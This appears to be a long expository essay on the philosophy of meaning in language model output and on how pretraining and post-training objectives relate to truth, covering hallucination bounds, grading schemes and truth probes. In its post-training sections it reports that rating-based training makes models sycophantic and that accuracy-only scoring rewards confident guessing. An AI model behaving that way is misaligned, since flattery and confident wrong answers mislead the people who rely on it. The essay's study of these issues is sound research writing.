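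Green instead uses J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, which is the act of uttering words as words of a certain vocabulary and grammar. A person can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" with some grasp of its grammar but without knowing that it means the dog barks, and what he utters can still be true. Dust that settles on a countertop in the same shape doesn't form words, because grammar didn't influence where it fell. Language models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that their output consists of real words with their usual meanings. He warns against inferring that a string has no linguistic meaning just because its producer didn't mean anything by it.

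The warning is sound, but sensitivity to grammar alone seems insufficient. English and English* have the same grammar, so grammar cannot explain why a model's output belongs to one rather than the other, but the history of the training text can. Green's approach therefore appears to need something like Koch's chain after all, though it may not need every detail of Kripke's theory of names.

Some philosophers hold that a language model means conjunction by "and" if it follows the rules for inferring "A and B" from A together with B, and each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a circuit with two switches follows the same pattern but expresses nothing. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B are propositions, so one must first show that the rest of the model's output has meaning.

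Grindrod takes another account of names from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which a community keeps a body of information connected with each name. Producers can add to this information because they can meet the bearer and recognize it. Consumers just use the name with information they have absorbed from others, as everyone now does with "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that models are consumers of every name they use. They have relevant information, since they can answer questions about a name's bearer and rephrase the answers. Evans also required an intention to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly to deal with names that have several bearers, such as "Sydney", which is also the name of a place in Nova Scotia. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that later discourse might settle which bearer is meant.

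### Content from function

A theory of reference can explain what "Canberra" stands for, but for a sentence or an internal state to have content, it must also be able to get things wrong. Smoke carries information about fire, yet smoke without fire is not a mistake. Function-based, or teleosemantic, theories of content try to explain what makes error possible.

They usually begin with biology. The function of hearts is to pump blood, because past hearts helped their owners to survive by pumping it, and this explains why there are still hearts. A heart that stops has the same function but fails to perform it. In the same way, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state represents something if three conditions hold:

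- it carries information about that thing;
- the system uses the state because of this information;
- evolution or learning has given the state the function of carrying it.

Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

Ruth Millikan extends the idea to language, arguing that speakers and hearers keep reproducing a word or grammatical form because it does something useful for both. The function of declarative sentences is to give hearers beliefs, and they perform it by corresponding to states of affairs. An utterance gets its function from the history of its form, so it can have a truth condition regardless of what the speaker had in mind. Grindrod argues that this account covers language models, because a model that learns where words occur also picks up the factors that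 led people to reproduce them, including the words' functions. A bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before, analyzes text too shallowly for its output to qualify. Grindrod does not say how deep the analysis must go, and admits that functions explain a model's output rather differently from a person's.

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply function-based theories to a model's internal states. The vector grounding problem, as they call it, is how the lists of numbers in a model could refer to anything in the world without a person to interpret them. It comes from a puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more symbols. Connecting words to camera images does not solve the problem, because it links one set of internal states to another without explaining how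 either refers to the world.

Information is the easier part of their solution. The people who wrote the training text were in contact with the world, and most human thoughts about enriched uranium depend on other people in the same way. Function is harder, because predicting tokens looks like a task about text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two answers:

- **Post-training.** If judges prefer accurate answers, training strengthens internal states because they track the facts, and so gives them the function of tracking the facts. Such a state can then be wrong, as when the model outputs "Sydney".
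- **Pretraining.** In some narrow domains, tracking the things described may be the most efficient way to predict the text. A network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello developed states that encode the board. When researchers changed the state for one square, its predictions of legal moves changed to match.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the answer from post-training with judges who rank responses only by factual accuracy. Real raters also reward other qualities, so it is less clear whether the model's states acquire the function of tracking facts or of tracking approval. The Othello result is more direct evidence of states that track the world, but the game has fixed rules and a small set of possible positions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière limit the conclusion to restricted domains.

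Grindrod finds it odd that meaning should depend on a fairly minor stage of training, when pretrained models already produce impressive text. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since simple animals have states with content and a complex system may have none. That reply is fair for internal states but would be less convincing for sentences, because a pretrained model and its post-trained successor can both output "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If a sentence gets its meaning from the history of its words, both outputs can mean the same thing, whatever the content of the states that produced them.

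### Ants, parrots and new names

Nobody in this dispute thinks that the ant has written an English sentence. The ant had no intention, but it also did not select words, belong to a chain of speakers or respond to grammar, and the functions of the words did not affect its path. Every theory can therefore explain the case, so it doesn't support the intention theory over the others.

Coelho Mollo and Millière give a more useful variation, in which an untrained model's random starting weights happen to equal those of a fully trained one. Its output would be just as fluent, but they hold that its states would have no content, because no learning gave them a function. Stone and Stojnić should agree that it produces no English words, since nothing connects its internal items to English speakers. The model would pass Green's test if that test is only whether grammar shapes the output, which is another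 reason to add a condition about history.

Suppose a parrot has learned to squawk "The capital of Australia is Canberra" from its owner. Unlike the ant, it has a causal connection to English speakers. This is awkward for Mandelkern and Linzen if they require only picking up a form from a community, and for Koch, since the parrot copies faithfully and has no contrary intention. They need to say that more than copying is necessary. Other accounts can more easily deny that the parrot expresses the proposition. The parrot is not sensitive to parts of speech, so it performs no phatic act. It has no store of information about Canberra, so it is not a consumer in Evans's sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière allow that a parrot's sounds may mean something, though usually not what the English words mean. A language model can use "Canberra" in new sentences and answer questions about the city, which on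 these accounts is a relevant difference from the parrot.

A new name has no earlier uses from which to inherit a reference. Stone and Stojnić discuss a test by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald in which OpenAI's GPT-4 had to invent a new name for a real historical figure and describe him. It produced "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The description fits Robespierre, and Lederman and Mahowald inferred that GPT-4 must have intended to refer to him. Stone and Stojnić disagree, because the text would still be about Robespierre if a friend had produced it while confusedly thinking of another revolutionary, Paul Barras.

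They say the same about names for things that did not exist before. Suppose a friend draws a rooster and a frog and writes "Ted is the rooster and Fred is the croaker", but meant the names the other way round. Ted is still the rooster. Koch also allows a model to introduce a name through a description, though not by pointing. Theories based on a word's history have more to explain. A follower of Millikan would have to derive the new name's function from the older practice of naming things, and a follower of Evans would have to explain how a mere consumer can start a naming practice. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the name would refer only in the reader's pretence.

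None of these complications arises with "The capital of Australia is Canberra". Its words have long been used for the city and the country, and it has one natural reading. On every account except Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, there is a good case that the sentence expresses the usual proposition and is true when a model outputs it. The slip about rats and the doctor's misdirected message make their premise about intentions doubtful, and given the words' causal history, an intention has little left to determine in so plain a sentence. Their objection is stronger for output like "She was wearing her red glasses", where neither the prompt nor the surrounding text may settle who "she" is. Even if they are right about everything, they would still describe the Sydney sentence as false on its most natural interpretation, so a fact-checker's work stays much the same.

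## What the next-token objective rewards

Whether training favors the Canberra sentence over the Sydney sentence is a separate question from what gives the Canberra sentence its meaning. In pretraining, the answer depends on the cross-entropy loss, a formula that measures how badly a model predicts its training text. In post-training, it depends on who or what scores the model's answers.

### The prediction with the lowest loss

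At each position in the training text, the loss is −ln q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 costs nothing, 0.5 costs 0.693 and 0.1 costs 2.303. The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. For a given context, the average loss over many documents is

L(q) = −Σ p(w) ln q(w),

where p(w) is the share of documents in which token w follows that context, and q(w) is the model's probability for w.

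Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the documents containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Sydney" and 40% with "Canberra". A model that matches these proportions has a loss of −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4 = 0.673. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Canberra" and 0.1 to "Sydney" has a loss of −0.6 ln 0.1 − 0.4 ln 0.9 = 1.424. The second model's loss is more than twice as high, even though it assigns a higher probability to the correct answer.

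No prediction does better than matching the shares. Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, use a standard identity to explain why:

L(q) = H(p) + D(p‖q).

The first term, H(p) = −Σ p(w) ln p(w), is the entropy of the text, which the model cannot reduce. The second, D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)), is the extra loss from predicting q when the text follows p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. In the example, the entropy is 0.673, and the second term adds 0.751 for the model that favours Canberra. The loss is therefore lowest when q is the conditional distribution of the training text, meaning the distribution of next tokens given what came before. A model that reached this minimum would produce "Sydney" in about 60 runs out of 100 under ordinary sampling, and in every run under greedy decoding.

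The words "given what came before" matter because real documents contain more than one sentence. Suppose that 40 of 100 documents read like encyclopedia articles and 60 like forum posts, and that 36 of the encyclopedia-like documents and 4 of the forum posts continue with "Canberra". Across all 100 documents, "Canberra" still has a 40% share. But a model that can tell the two kinds of document apart does best by giving "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 in the first kind and about 0.07 in the second, which lowers its average loss from 0.673 to 0.277. A probability of 0.9 is therefore optimal in an encyclopedia-like context, even though it led to a high loss when applied to all documents.

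Pretraining thus rewards sensitivity to the kind of source, to the extent that the text reveals it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) made the source explicit by putting each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training. On a test of everyday knowledge, a model with 1.6 billion weights trained this way scored 60.9 when the address of a trivia site preceded the question, 54.7 with no address, and 53.6 with the address of the forum 4chan. For a model with ordinary pretraining, adding addresses invented to suit each test barely changed the average score over ten tests, from 55.7 to 55.8, presumably because addresses had not been a useful cue in its training text.

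Cues of this kind do not always indicate accuracy. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026, *Whose Facts Win?*) gave 13 open-weight models passages that contradicted each other. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's information could reverse this preference.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves a related result about the optimum itself. Two authors might contribute equally to the training text, one always writing that Canberra is Australia's capital and the other always denying it. If each author's style is a strong but imperfect clue to who is writing, the best predictor might give the claim a probability of 0.9 in the first style and 0.1 in the second. If these probabilities were prices for a bet that pays 1 if the claim is true, a trader could sell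 the bet at 0.9, buy it back at 0.1, and gain 0.8 whatever the capital is. Dragonevskiy does not regard the difference as a mistake in probability, since style is evidence about who is writing. But a user who phrases a question in the second style has not made Canberra less likely to be the capital, because style is not evidence about Australia. More data would not remove the difference, because even a model that reached the optimum would have it.

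### The same loss for whole documents

So far the loss has concerned one token at a time. Taking logarithms of the chain rule gives

−ln P(t₁, …, tₙ) = −ln P(t₁) − ln P(t₂ | t₁) − … − ln P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁),

so the token losses add up to the loss on the whole sequence. With the probabilities used earlier for "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (0.05, 0.001, 0.6, 0.01, 0.3 and 0.8), the six losses are 3.00, 6.91, 0.51, 4.61, 1.20 and 0.22. They sum to 16.45, which is also −ln of the string probability of about 7 in 100 million.

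The objective therefore applies to sentences, paragraphs and essays as much as to tokens. A model lowers its loss by drawing the right conclusion from an argument's premises, or by keeping a character's name the same for forty pages, because doing so makes the later tokens easier to predict.

The gap between text and the world is a more serious obstacle to truth than the gap between tokens and sentences, which matters less than it seems to. Suppose Australia moved its capital to Sydney overnight and nobody wrote about it. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" would become false, but the loss on every document would stay the same. The formula contains only p, the distribution of the text, and q, the model's predictions, so facts about the world affect the loss only by affecting what people write.

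### The argument from the objective

Many people infer what a model can do from what its training objective mentions. *Caveat Lector* (2024), on language models in legal practice, holds that models don't understand language and traces this limitation to their training in word prediction. An argument about truth can take the same form:

1. Training optimises a language model only to predict tokens.
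2. Tokens are neither true nor false.
3. Therefore, a language model cannot track truth.

The first premise is roughly right for pretraining, and the second is right. But the conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that a system acquires only what its objective specifies.

The next-token objective rewards learning grammar, even though the cross-entropy formula contains no nouns, verbs or rules of agreement. After "The keys to the cabinet", the next token is more likely to be "are" than "is", and a model can predict this reliably only if it connects the verb to "keys" and ignores the nearer noun "cabinet". *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) compares the claim that models only predict tokens to the view that evolution is only about genes. Selection acts on genes, but one cannot explain which genes spread without describing the organisms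 they build. Similarly, a model produces text token by token, but explaining why it produces good sentences requires describing the structure it has learned.

Next-token prediction also rewards learning which chess moves are legal. When a model is trained on games written as lists of moves, the loss function has no term for the board or the rules. But every recorded move is legal, so any probability the model gives to illegal moves raises the loss, and at the minimum they get none. To predict only legal moves, the model needs some record of where the pieces are. A network trained on Othello moves developed internal states that encode the board, and Dragonevskiy cites that line of research as evidence against the view that next-token predictors learn only correlations between words.

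The hidden premise is therefore false, and the argument is an example of the redescription fallacy described earlier. *Predictive Minds* (2023) notes that the trained model is distinct from the training process and need not share that process's objective.

A defender of the argument can adopt a better premise, that a system acquires only what *helps* it meet its objective. This fits the comparisons with grammar and legal chess moves, which help with prediction because the training text follows those rules almost everywhere. Truth is different because people write many false sentences, and the loss rewards a model for predicting those as well. If bishops jumped over other pieces in 60% of the recorded games, a well-trained chess model would make them jump too. Under the better premise, whether tracking truth helps is an open question. The answer depends on how the truth of sentences is related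 to the rest of the text, including whether truth is itself a variable that makes text easier to predict. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes the modest version of the point, that a language model doesn't work with a model of the world directly, so any such model has to emerge indirectly. Some of the failures it lists as evidence, such as losing track of entities in a story, are failures of the models of that time.

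*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests what models learn when correct and incorrect solutions are equally common in their training text. Krestnikov trained small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing exactly twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. He then compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all the errors his program could have generated for that problem. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would give the correct solution 50% of the combined probability.

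When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59% in a model with 86 million weights, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, the share in the larger model was 48.8%, and Krestnikov attributes most of the shortfall from 50% to the false solutions being slightly shorter. However, models still preferred the correct solution when a different single false rule corrupted only one step, and he has no tested explanation for this. Two further experiments, designed to show that models prefer true answers because they are easier to compress, failed to do so.

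The cross-entropy loss is lowest at 50% in both conditions, so the objective alone cannot explain the 59%, which must come from how a limited network learns. People who get Australia's capital wrong tend to give the same answer, Sydney, so that error is closer to the consistent rule than to the random errors.

Another gap in the argument from the objective is that people rarely use a pretrained model alone. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) gives the example of GeneGPT, a system whose language model can query genetics databases. The model still only predicts tokens, but some of those tokens are queries, and the system adds the results to the model's context. GeneGPT scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. If someone updates a database to reflect new facts, the system's answers can change too, even though the model's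 weights stay the same.

### False sentences from true text

Given the shares in the Sydney example, a model goes wrong because it predicts its training text well. But pretraining also leads to false sentences even when the training text contains none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) explain this by relating the rate at which a model generates errors to the difficulty of classifying statements as valid or not.

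They start with a finite set of plausible strings, divided into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and assume that only valid strings occur in the training text. They then define a test. Half of its items come from the distribution of the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test if we count a string as valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the rate at which the model misclassifies items ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and err the probability that it generates an error. Then

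err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the strings it classifies as valid and the total probability of those strings in the training distribution. This is a weak measure of calibration, like checking whether a weather forecaster's average prediction matches how often it rains.

As an invented case, let the strings be statements of the birthdays of 1,000 people, who are all equally likely to come up. There are 1,000 valid strings and 364,000 errors, so the threshold is 1/364,000. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays, and for each of the other 200 people it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Every string about those 200 people gets a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold, so the model classifies them all as errors. It is wrong about the 200 true ones. They make up a fifth of the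 valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The 800 known birthdays have the same total probability in the model as in the text, so δ is 0. The inequality then gives

err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197.

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 0.199, so the bound is very tight here.

The model could avoid all these errors by never mentioning the 200 people. Then δ would be 0.2 and the inequality would allow an error rate of zero. But the loss would be infinite, because the training text contains true sentences about those people, to which the model would give zero probability. Kalai and colleagues show more generally that if δ is not zero, the model can lower its loss just by scaling the probabilities of the strings above the threshold up or down. Training therefore tends to make δ small, which makes errors harder to avoid.

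This is consistent with the earlier result about the minimum. If the training text is free of errors, a model that matched its distribution exactly would generate none. But the model must estimate the distribution from a limited sample. Spelling and grammar recur everywhere, so a sample is enough to learn them, but nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. The proof applies to any model fitted to a distribution of text, so the errors don't come from generating text one token at a time. Kalai and colleagues remark that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

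How many such facts a model lacks can be estimated from the facts that occur only once in its training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large sample turned up just once, then roughly a fifth of the facts one meets next will be new. For facts with no pattern behind them, Kalai and colleagues prove that with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

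where s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs only once, m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and N is the number of training examples. If s is 0.2, m is 364, N is 100 million and δ is 0, the error rate is at least about 18%.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the *Nature* version) contrasts birthdays with the capitals of countries. Capitals appear many times in the training text, so s is close to zero and the bound is uninformative. Models rarely get them wrong. If a pretrained model does output "The capital of Australia is Sydney", this is more plausibly because the error is common in texts like the one in its context than because the fact is rare.

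### Scoring whole answers

Post-training often begins with the same cross-entropy loss on different text. Developers choose examples with good answers, so a model that matches the distribution of the examples will tend to give good answers too. The loss still has no term for whether the text is true, but people who know something about the world selected it.

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured one effect of this in sixteen models. While a model reasoned through a problem, they repeatedly estimated how certain it was of its eventual answer and how much probability it gave to the correct one. They then computed the correlation between gaining certainty and approaching the correct answer. This correlation was often weak or negative in pretrained models. It was −0.32 for the pretrained version of Llama-3.1-8B on a set of school mathematics problems, so the model tended to move away from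 the correct answer as it became more certain. It was 0.76 for the version trained to follow instructions. But the pretrained Qwen2.5-14B reached 0.78, so post-training is not the only way to produce a strong positive correlation.

Later stages replace the loss with a reward. The model generates a complete answer y to a prompt x, something assigns it a score R(x, y), and training changes the weights to increase the expected score

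Σ q(y | x) R(x, y),

where the sum runs over possible answers. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra, not Sydney as many people think" are very different strings, but they can receive the same score because they give the same answer.

Maximising a score also has a different optimum from matching a distribution. Suppose that 60% of raters approve of the answer "Sydney" and 40% of "Canberra", and that the score is the share who approve. A model that matched the raters would answer "Sydney" 60% of the time, but a model gets the highest expected score by answering "Sydney" every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which weakens this effect without reversing it. If the raters are mostly right, maximising the score turns a model that is often right into one that is almost always right, but if they are mostly wrong, the model becomes almost always wrong.

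Training on people's ratings rewards whatever the raters approve of, and truth is only one of those things. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns scientists that this training makes models sycophantic, so they tend to agree with a researcher who has asked for criticism. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that the training rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. Models still generally become more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that post-training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which a pretrained model copies from its training text.

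When GPT-4 and Claude 3 were new, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans suggested how this might work. In his dialogue on truthfulness, he proposes that a model answering without writing out any reasoning combines many human answers from its training text. It gives more weight to those that are relevant and that resemble sources which led to truthful answers in post-training. In the example above, rewarding "Canberra" would then teach the model to answer as an encyclopedia would, which would improve its answers on other subjects too. Evans calls parts of this account speculative. The account also implies that the method fails wherever nearly all human sources share a mistake.

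Grzankowski and colleagues hold that post-training changes what a model is for. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started improving it for children. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a product for displacing water because its makers did not redesign it as a lubricant. Post-training is like the Play-Doh case because developers adjust the model to answer questions well. However, the model's new function need not be telling the truth. On this account, if developers optimise the model to satisfy users, its new function is to satisfy them.

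Automatic checks take the rater's opinion out of the reward, and what they select for depends on the check:

- **An answer key** rewards agreement with the key, which is only as accurate as whoever wrote it. A model can also reach the right number by bad reasoning.
- **Tests of a computer program** reward passing those tests. The program may still fail on an input that none of them covers.
- **A proof checker** is a program that verifies whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the checker works and the axioms are true, the statement proved is true.

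A proof checker comes closest to rewarding truth, but it rewards only the truth of the formal statement. If a model translates an English question into the wrong formula and proves that formula, the proof passes the check but may still mislead the user. Facts such as where the Australian Parliament meets can't be proved from axioms at all. For questions in ordinary language, developers often use another language model as the grader, and Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that such graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers, even in mathematics.

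### Why guessing pays

Even perfectly accurate grading can favour false answers if it gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. A model with probability c of being right expects c points for answering and none for "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday, which earns 1/365 of a point on average, scores better than admitting uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests of language models and found only one that gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Such tests shape models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose among methods and versions, while a post-training reward of the same form shapes them directly.

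On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. Its GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is the better model by accuracy, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

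Kalai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Pro answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain when its answers disagreed. Accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change, even though wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%.

Their remedy is to state the scoring rule in the question and to penalise errors. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, answering has a positive expected score only when c is greater than t. With a penalty of 3 points, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that such errors are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) applied a similar idea to training, by giving models some reward for "I don't know" as well as for answers that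 passed an automatic check. A moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. If the reward were as large as for a correct answer, a model could get full marks by never answering.

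## How text prediction can produce an internal signal of truth

Probes can often use a model's activations to classify statements in its context as true or false, even though the pretraining text has no such labels. In many models, a single direction in activation space separates true statements from false ones. Training on next-token prediction could produce such a signal if information about whether a text is truthful helped the model predict the rest of it. Two related hypotheses explain why it might help.

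### Groups of reliable writers

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) calls the people and outlets that write the training text "agents". No agent is right about everything, but agents that are usually right may resemble each other, for example in their formal style or in the facts they agree on. A model can group them into a truthful "persona". If a passage about Australian rivers fits that persona, the model can raise the probability of "Canberra" when the passage goes on to name the capital.

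Recognising an encyclopedia by its style is enough to lower a model's loss. Under the persona hypothesis, the model also connects reliable writers across subjects, so what it learns about truthfulness in one subject carries over to others.

Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, with questions that people often answer wrongly. A probe given only the model's activations for the question could predict with up to about 70% accuracy whether the answer would be truthful. This is a modest result, because always predicting "untruthful" would have been right 61% of the time on one sample of the questions. Further training on truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia didn't help.

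Some of the gain may be superficial, because many questions rest on a false assumption and "no" is often the right answer. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error.

In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested where the persona comes from by training small models on equations from invented agents. Each operator had a correct and an incorrect meaning, so one agent might treat a symbol as addition and another as subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents were right about nearly every operator and others were wrong about nearly every one. Models trained on this version extended an agent's tendency to be right or wrong to an operator they had never seen that agent use. In another version, each agent was right about a different few operators, and no clear pattern emerged. Both versions included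 every correct meaning, so the difference came from how the correct meanings were distributed among agents.

Probes could also recover both the correct and the incorrect answer from a model's activations, whichever agent the equation came from. The model seems to have computed both answers and then chosen between them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to chatbots in *The Persona Selection Model*, arguing that post-training brings out and refines one of the characters learned in pretraining.

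### True statements near true statements

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) simplify the persona hypothesis. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a text containing the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat. This version doesn't depend on style, so a model could benefit from tracking truth even if reliable and unreliable authors wrote in exactly the same way.

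Their evidence from real text comes from *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of articles in which each mention of an event has a label for whether the event is a fact. Ravfogel and colleagues kept 71,274 mentions labelled certainly true or certainly false, from 2,913 articles, and 2.09% of these were false. If false mentions were scattered at random, the probability that two mentions from the same article were both false would be 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual figure was 0.0009, about twice as high.

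These numbers are weaker evidence than they look, because the annotators judged each event only by what the article said about it. They would label the move certainly false in the true sentence "Parliament did not move to Sydney" and certainly true in the false sentence "Parliament moved to Sydney". The figures therefore show that reports of things not happening cluster in the same articles, not that false claims do.

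The clustering is also slight. If all the labels in an article were the same, learning one would remove all the uncertainty about another, which is 0.10 nats at this rate. With the measured figures, it removes about 0.0002 nats. Small clues can add up over the many statements in a long document, and some websites are plausibly much less reliable than others. How strongly falsehoods cluster in pretraining text is still unknown.

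### What one hidden bit is worth

Ravfogel and colleagues built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds perfectly. Every text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, another subject and another attribute. With probability ρ the text is true and both attributes are correct, as in "Australia Canberra France Paris". Otherwise both attributes are random choices from a list of n, as in "Australia Lima France Oslo". A single hidden bit, true or false, therefore determines how both attributes are chosen.

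Consider a model that has memorised every correct attribute and must predict the last token. If it ignores the hidden bit, its best prediction gives "Paris" a probability of about ρ and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/n. For large n, its cross-entropy loss is −ln ρ on true texts and −ln(1 − ρ) + ln n on false ones, which averages to

−ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) ln n.

If the model knows the bit, it predicts "Paris" with certainty in true texts and loses nothing. In false texts it spreads its probability evenly and loses ln n, so its average loss is (1 − ρ) ln n. The saving from knowing the bit is the difference between the two averages:

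H₂(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ).

This is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain the bit is. It peaks at 0.693 nats when half the texts are true. When 99% are true, it is 0.056 nats, and about four-fifths of that comes from the rare false texts. On each false text, the model lowers its loss by 4.61 nats by not confidently predicting "Paris", compared with 0.01 nats on each true text.

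The model can work out from the first two tokens whether the text is true. "Australia Lima" shows that it is false, and "Australia Canberra" makes it almost certain that it is true, since a random attribute is right only one time in n.

### How a small network computes the bit

Ravfogel and colleagues traced the calculation in a one-layer network. In its simplest version, each entry in an activation stands for one thing, such as having read "Australia" or predicting "Canberra" next. The layer adds up contributions from the tokens so far. The contributions vary in size in a trained network, but if they are all 1, the calculation goes as follows.

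1. **Recall.** "Australia" adds 1 to the entry for predicting "Canberra", its stored attribute, and subtracts 1 from the entry for having read "Australia".
2. **Comparison.** If the next token is "Canberra", it does the reverse, adding 1 to the entry for having read "Australia" and subtracting 1 from the entry for predicting "Canberra". Everything cancels. If the next token is "Lima", its contributions go to the entries for "Peru" and "Lima" instead, and four entries remain.
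3. **Normalisation.** The network divides the activation by its length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This turns a difference in leftovers into a difference that a probe can read.

At the attribute's position, the activation also has an entry of 1 for the token itself and another for its position in the text. The layer averages the contributions of the two tokens, so each leftover entry has size ½. The activation therefore has length √2 in a true text and √(2 + 4 × ¼) = √3 in a false one. After normalisation, the position entry is 0.71 in true texts and 0.58 in false ones, whatever the subject. A probe can tell true texts from false ones by checking whether that entry is above 0.64.

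Before normalisation, no linear probe could separate the true pairs from the false ones. The activations for "Australia Canberra" and "France Paris" have the same sum as those for "Australia Paris" and "France Canberra", so no straight boundary can put the first two on one side and the last two on the other.

Normalisation also improves the prediction of the last token. After a true pair, the activation is shorter, so dividing by its length gives "Paris" a higher score. After a false pair, "Paris" has the same score as "Canberra", the attribute recalled for the first subject, and the prediction is less confident.

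A version with all its weights trained, using 512 subjects and 99% true texts, learned in two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of 128 texts, it had memorised the attributes and gave the correct one a probability near 1, even in false texts. Linear separation appeared abruptly only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network stopped confidently predicting correct attributes in false texts. The delay was longer when false texts were rarer, and separation did not appear when there were none.

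### Signs of the same process in language models

Small networks with up to nine layers showed the same two phases when Ravfogel and colleagues trained them on English sentences, paired so that both were true or both false. In Pythia-6.9B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, the truth signal lagged behind memorisation, but the two overlapped for most of training. The model could complete 24% of the test facts after 3,000 training steps, 66% after 20,000 and 88% at the end. Over the same period, the AUROC of a probe for whether the preceding sentences were true rose from 0.59 to 0.75 and then 0.83. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that normalisation created the separation in Pythia, where it built up gradually over many layers. The one-layer mechanism therefore shows that prediction *can* produce a truth signal, but large models probably compute theirs in some other way.

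The hypothesis also predicts that a model is less likely to continue with a true sentence after false ones. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B with sentences about which language a person speaks. The correct language was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones.

They then tried to reverse the effect by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They took the average activation for true sentences, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the difference to the activations in one layer. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. The direction that separates true from false therefore affects what the model predicts. The test doesn't show how the model acquired this direction. A model that had learned to continue any pattern in its context might also predict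 another wrong answer after a list of them, whether or not falsehoods cluster in its training text.

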